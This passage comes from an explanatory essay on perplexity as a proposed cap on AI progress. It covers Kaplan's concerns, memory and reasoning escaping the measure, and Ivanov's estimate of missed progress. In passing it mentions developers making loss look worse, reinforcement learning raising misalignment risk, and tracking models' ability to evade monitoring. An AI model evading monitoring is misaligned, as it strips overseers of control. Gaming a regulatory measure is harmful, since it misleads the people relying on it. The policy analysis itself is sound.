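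Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that developers' figures are hard to compare because developers split text into tokens differently, but still considers the measure highly useful.

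The formula for L doesn't include memory, so an agent's loss is the same whether its folder is empty or holds ten years of notes. Reasoning step by step doesn't lower perplexity either, as OpenAI acknowledges, although it makes models far better at many tasks. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity misses. Among reasoning models with public weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the ability of the best such models. If the same holds for other models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

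An evaluator could put an agent's notes in the context window and measure the loss again, but the result would say little about their value. Suppose a note raises the probability of one crucial token from 10% to 95% in a file of 10,000 tokens, and changes nothing else. The loss falls by

ln(0.95 / 0.10) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0002

The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is several hundred times as large, yet that one token might decide whether the agent's program works.

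According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators could test the first two with and without memory. The third measure would include the effect of accumulated notes without a special test if a developer's own research agents use them, because the notes would affect the speed of the research. Perplexity could reflect that effect only later, if the faster research produced a model with a lower loss.
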